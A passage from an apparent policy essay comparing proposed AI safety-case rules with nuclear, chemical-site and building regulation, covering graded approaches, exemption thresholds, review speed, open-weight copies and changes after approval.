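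No regulator approves these safety cases before doctors use the software, so enforcement depends on buyers asking for them. A doctor who can sign up for a scribe in a few minutes may not know the standard exists. The problem could be worse for the CV-screening tool. A hospital has a duty to its patients and may have to compensate them, whereas an employer has less reason to check a vendor's evidence on behalf of applicants it will never meet. A graded AI law would need occasional inspections of low-risk products and penalties for having no safety case.

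### Nuclear safety and the graded approach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which writes safety standards that many countries build into their own rules, requires a safety assessment for facilities as different as nuclear power stations and dental X-ray rooms. Under its graded approach, the scope and detail of the assessment depend mainly on how much harm the radiation could do. A dentist can rely on a standard room design and a few measurements, but the operator of a power reactor has to analyse how equipment failures, human errors and events such as earthquakes could combine to release radioactive material.

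The IAEA also considers how complex a facility is and how much experience there is with its design. A novel reactor needs more evidence than a familiar one of the same power. AI scope rules mostly ignore novelty, though it would be a useful addition. System B reaches A's level of capability with less compute, perhaps because its developer used a new training method. B could be as dangerous as A, but reviewers would have less experience of how such a model fails, which is a reason to ask for more evidence than they would for A.

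Even nuclear regulation has a lower limit. The IAEA's standards allow regulators to exempt sources that would give any individual a dose of only about 10 microsieverts a year, less than half a percent of the average dose from natural radiation. The usual example is household smoke detectors, many of which contain a tiny amount of radioactive americium. Scientists used that dose to calculate how much of each radioactive material an exempt source could contain, so an inspector can apply the rule by measuring the material.

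Nuclear regulators first decided what risk was acceptable and then calculated a measurable threshold from it. Legislators chose compute thresholds in the reverse order. Nobody can yet calculate how many FLOP correspond to an acceptable chance of a pandemic, because there is no known relationship between compute and harm like the one between radioactive material and dose. An AI regulator can still copy the exemption for trivial risks, using facts such as whether a system can write text or connect to the internet.

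AI regulation also can't copy the pace of nuclear regulation. British regulators spent about five years, from 2017 to 2022, assessing one reactor design, the UK HPR1000. A five-year review is short compared with the 60 years a reactor may run. An AI model may be out of date within a year, and by then anyone may be able to download an equivalent. A regulator that took five years to assess a model would in practice ban it, while people used similar models from developers the regulator couldn't control.

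### Copies, attackers and changes after approval

COMAH applies to a site under one operator's control. If the site becomes dangerous, an inspector knows where it is and the operator can drain the tanks. A similar rule could work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so its review has to come before release. A residential tower's safety case, by contrast, can come after people have moved in.

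These regimes also deal mainly with accidents. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have historically kept safety cases separate from security cases, which deal with deliberate attacks. A criminal who wants a model's help with a cyberattack might study its safety report for gaps. Failure rates from past use are good evidence about equipment such as valves but much weaker evidence about attackers, who change their methods. A safety case for a frontier model has to cover both accidents and attacks, so its reviewers need to include security experts as well as safety engineers.

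Buildings and chemical sites can become more dangerous after they are approved. Grenfell Tower opened in the 1970s, and a refurbishment completed in 2016 covered it with combustible cladding. In England, the regulator must now approve most building work on a tower before it starts, as well as major changes to approved plans. Operators of chemical sites must tell the authorities in advance if they plan to hold significantly more of a dangerous substance. An AI law could likewise require approval or notice before a developer gives an approved model new tools or trains it further.

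A model can also gain abilities without any decision by its developer, for example when another company connects it to new tools. COMAH requires operators to review their safety reports at least every five years, and British nuclear sites do a full review about every ten years. For a model in wide use, even a yearly review could come too late. Someone would have to watch for events that invalidate its safety case, and after an open-weight release this would probably be a public body such as AISI.
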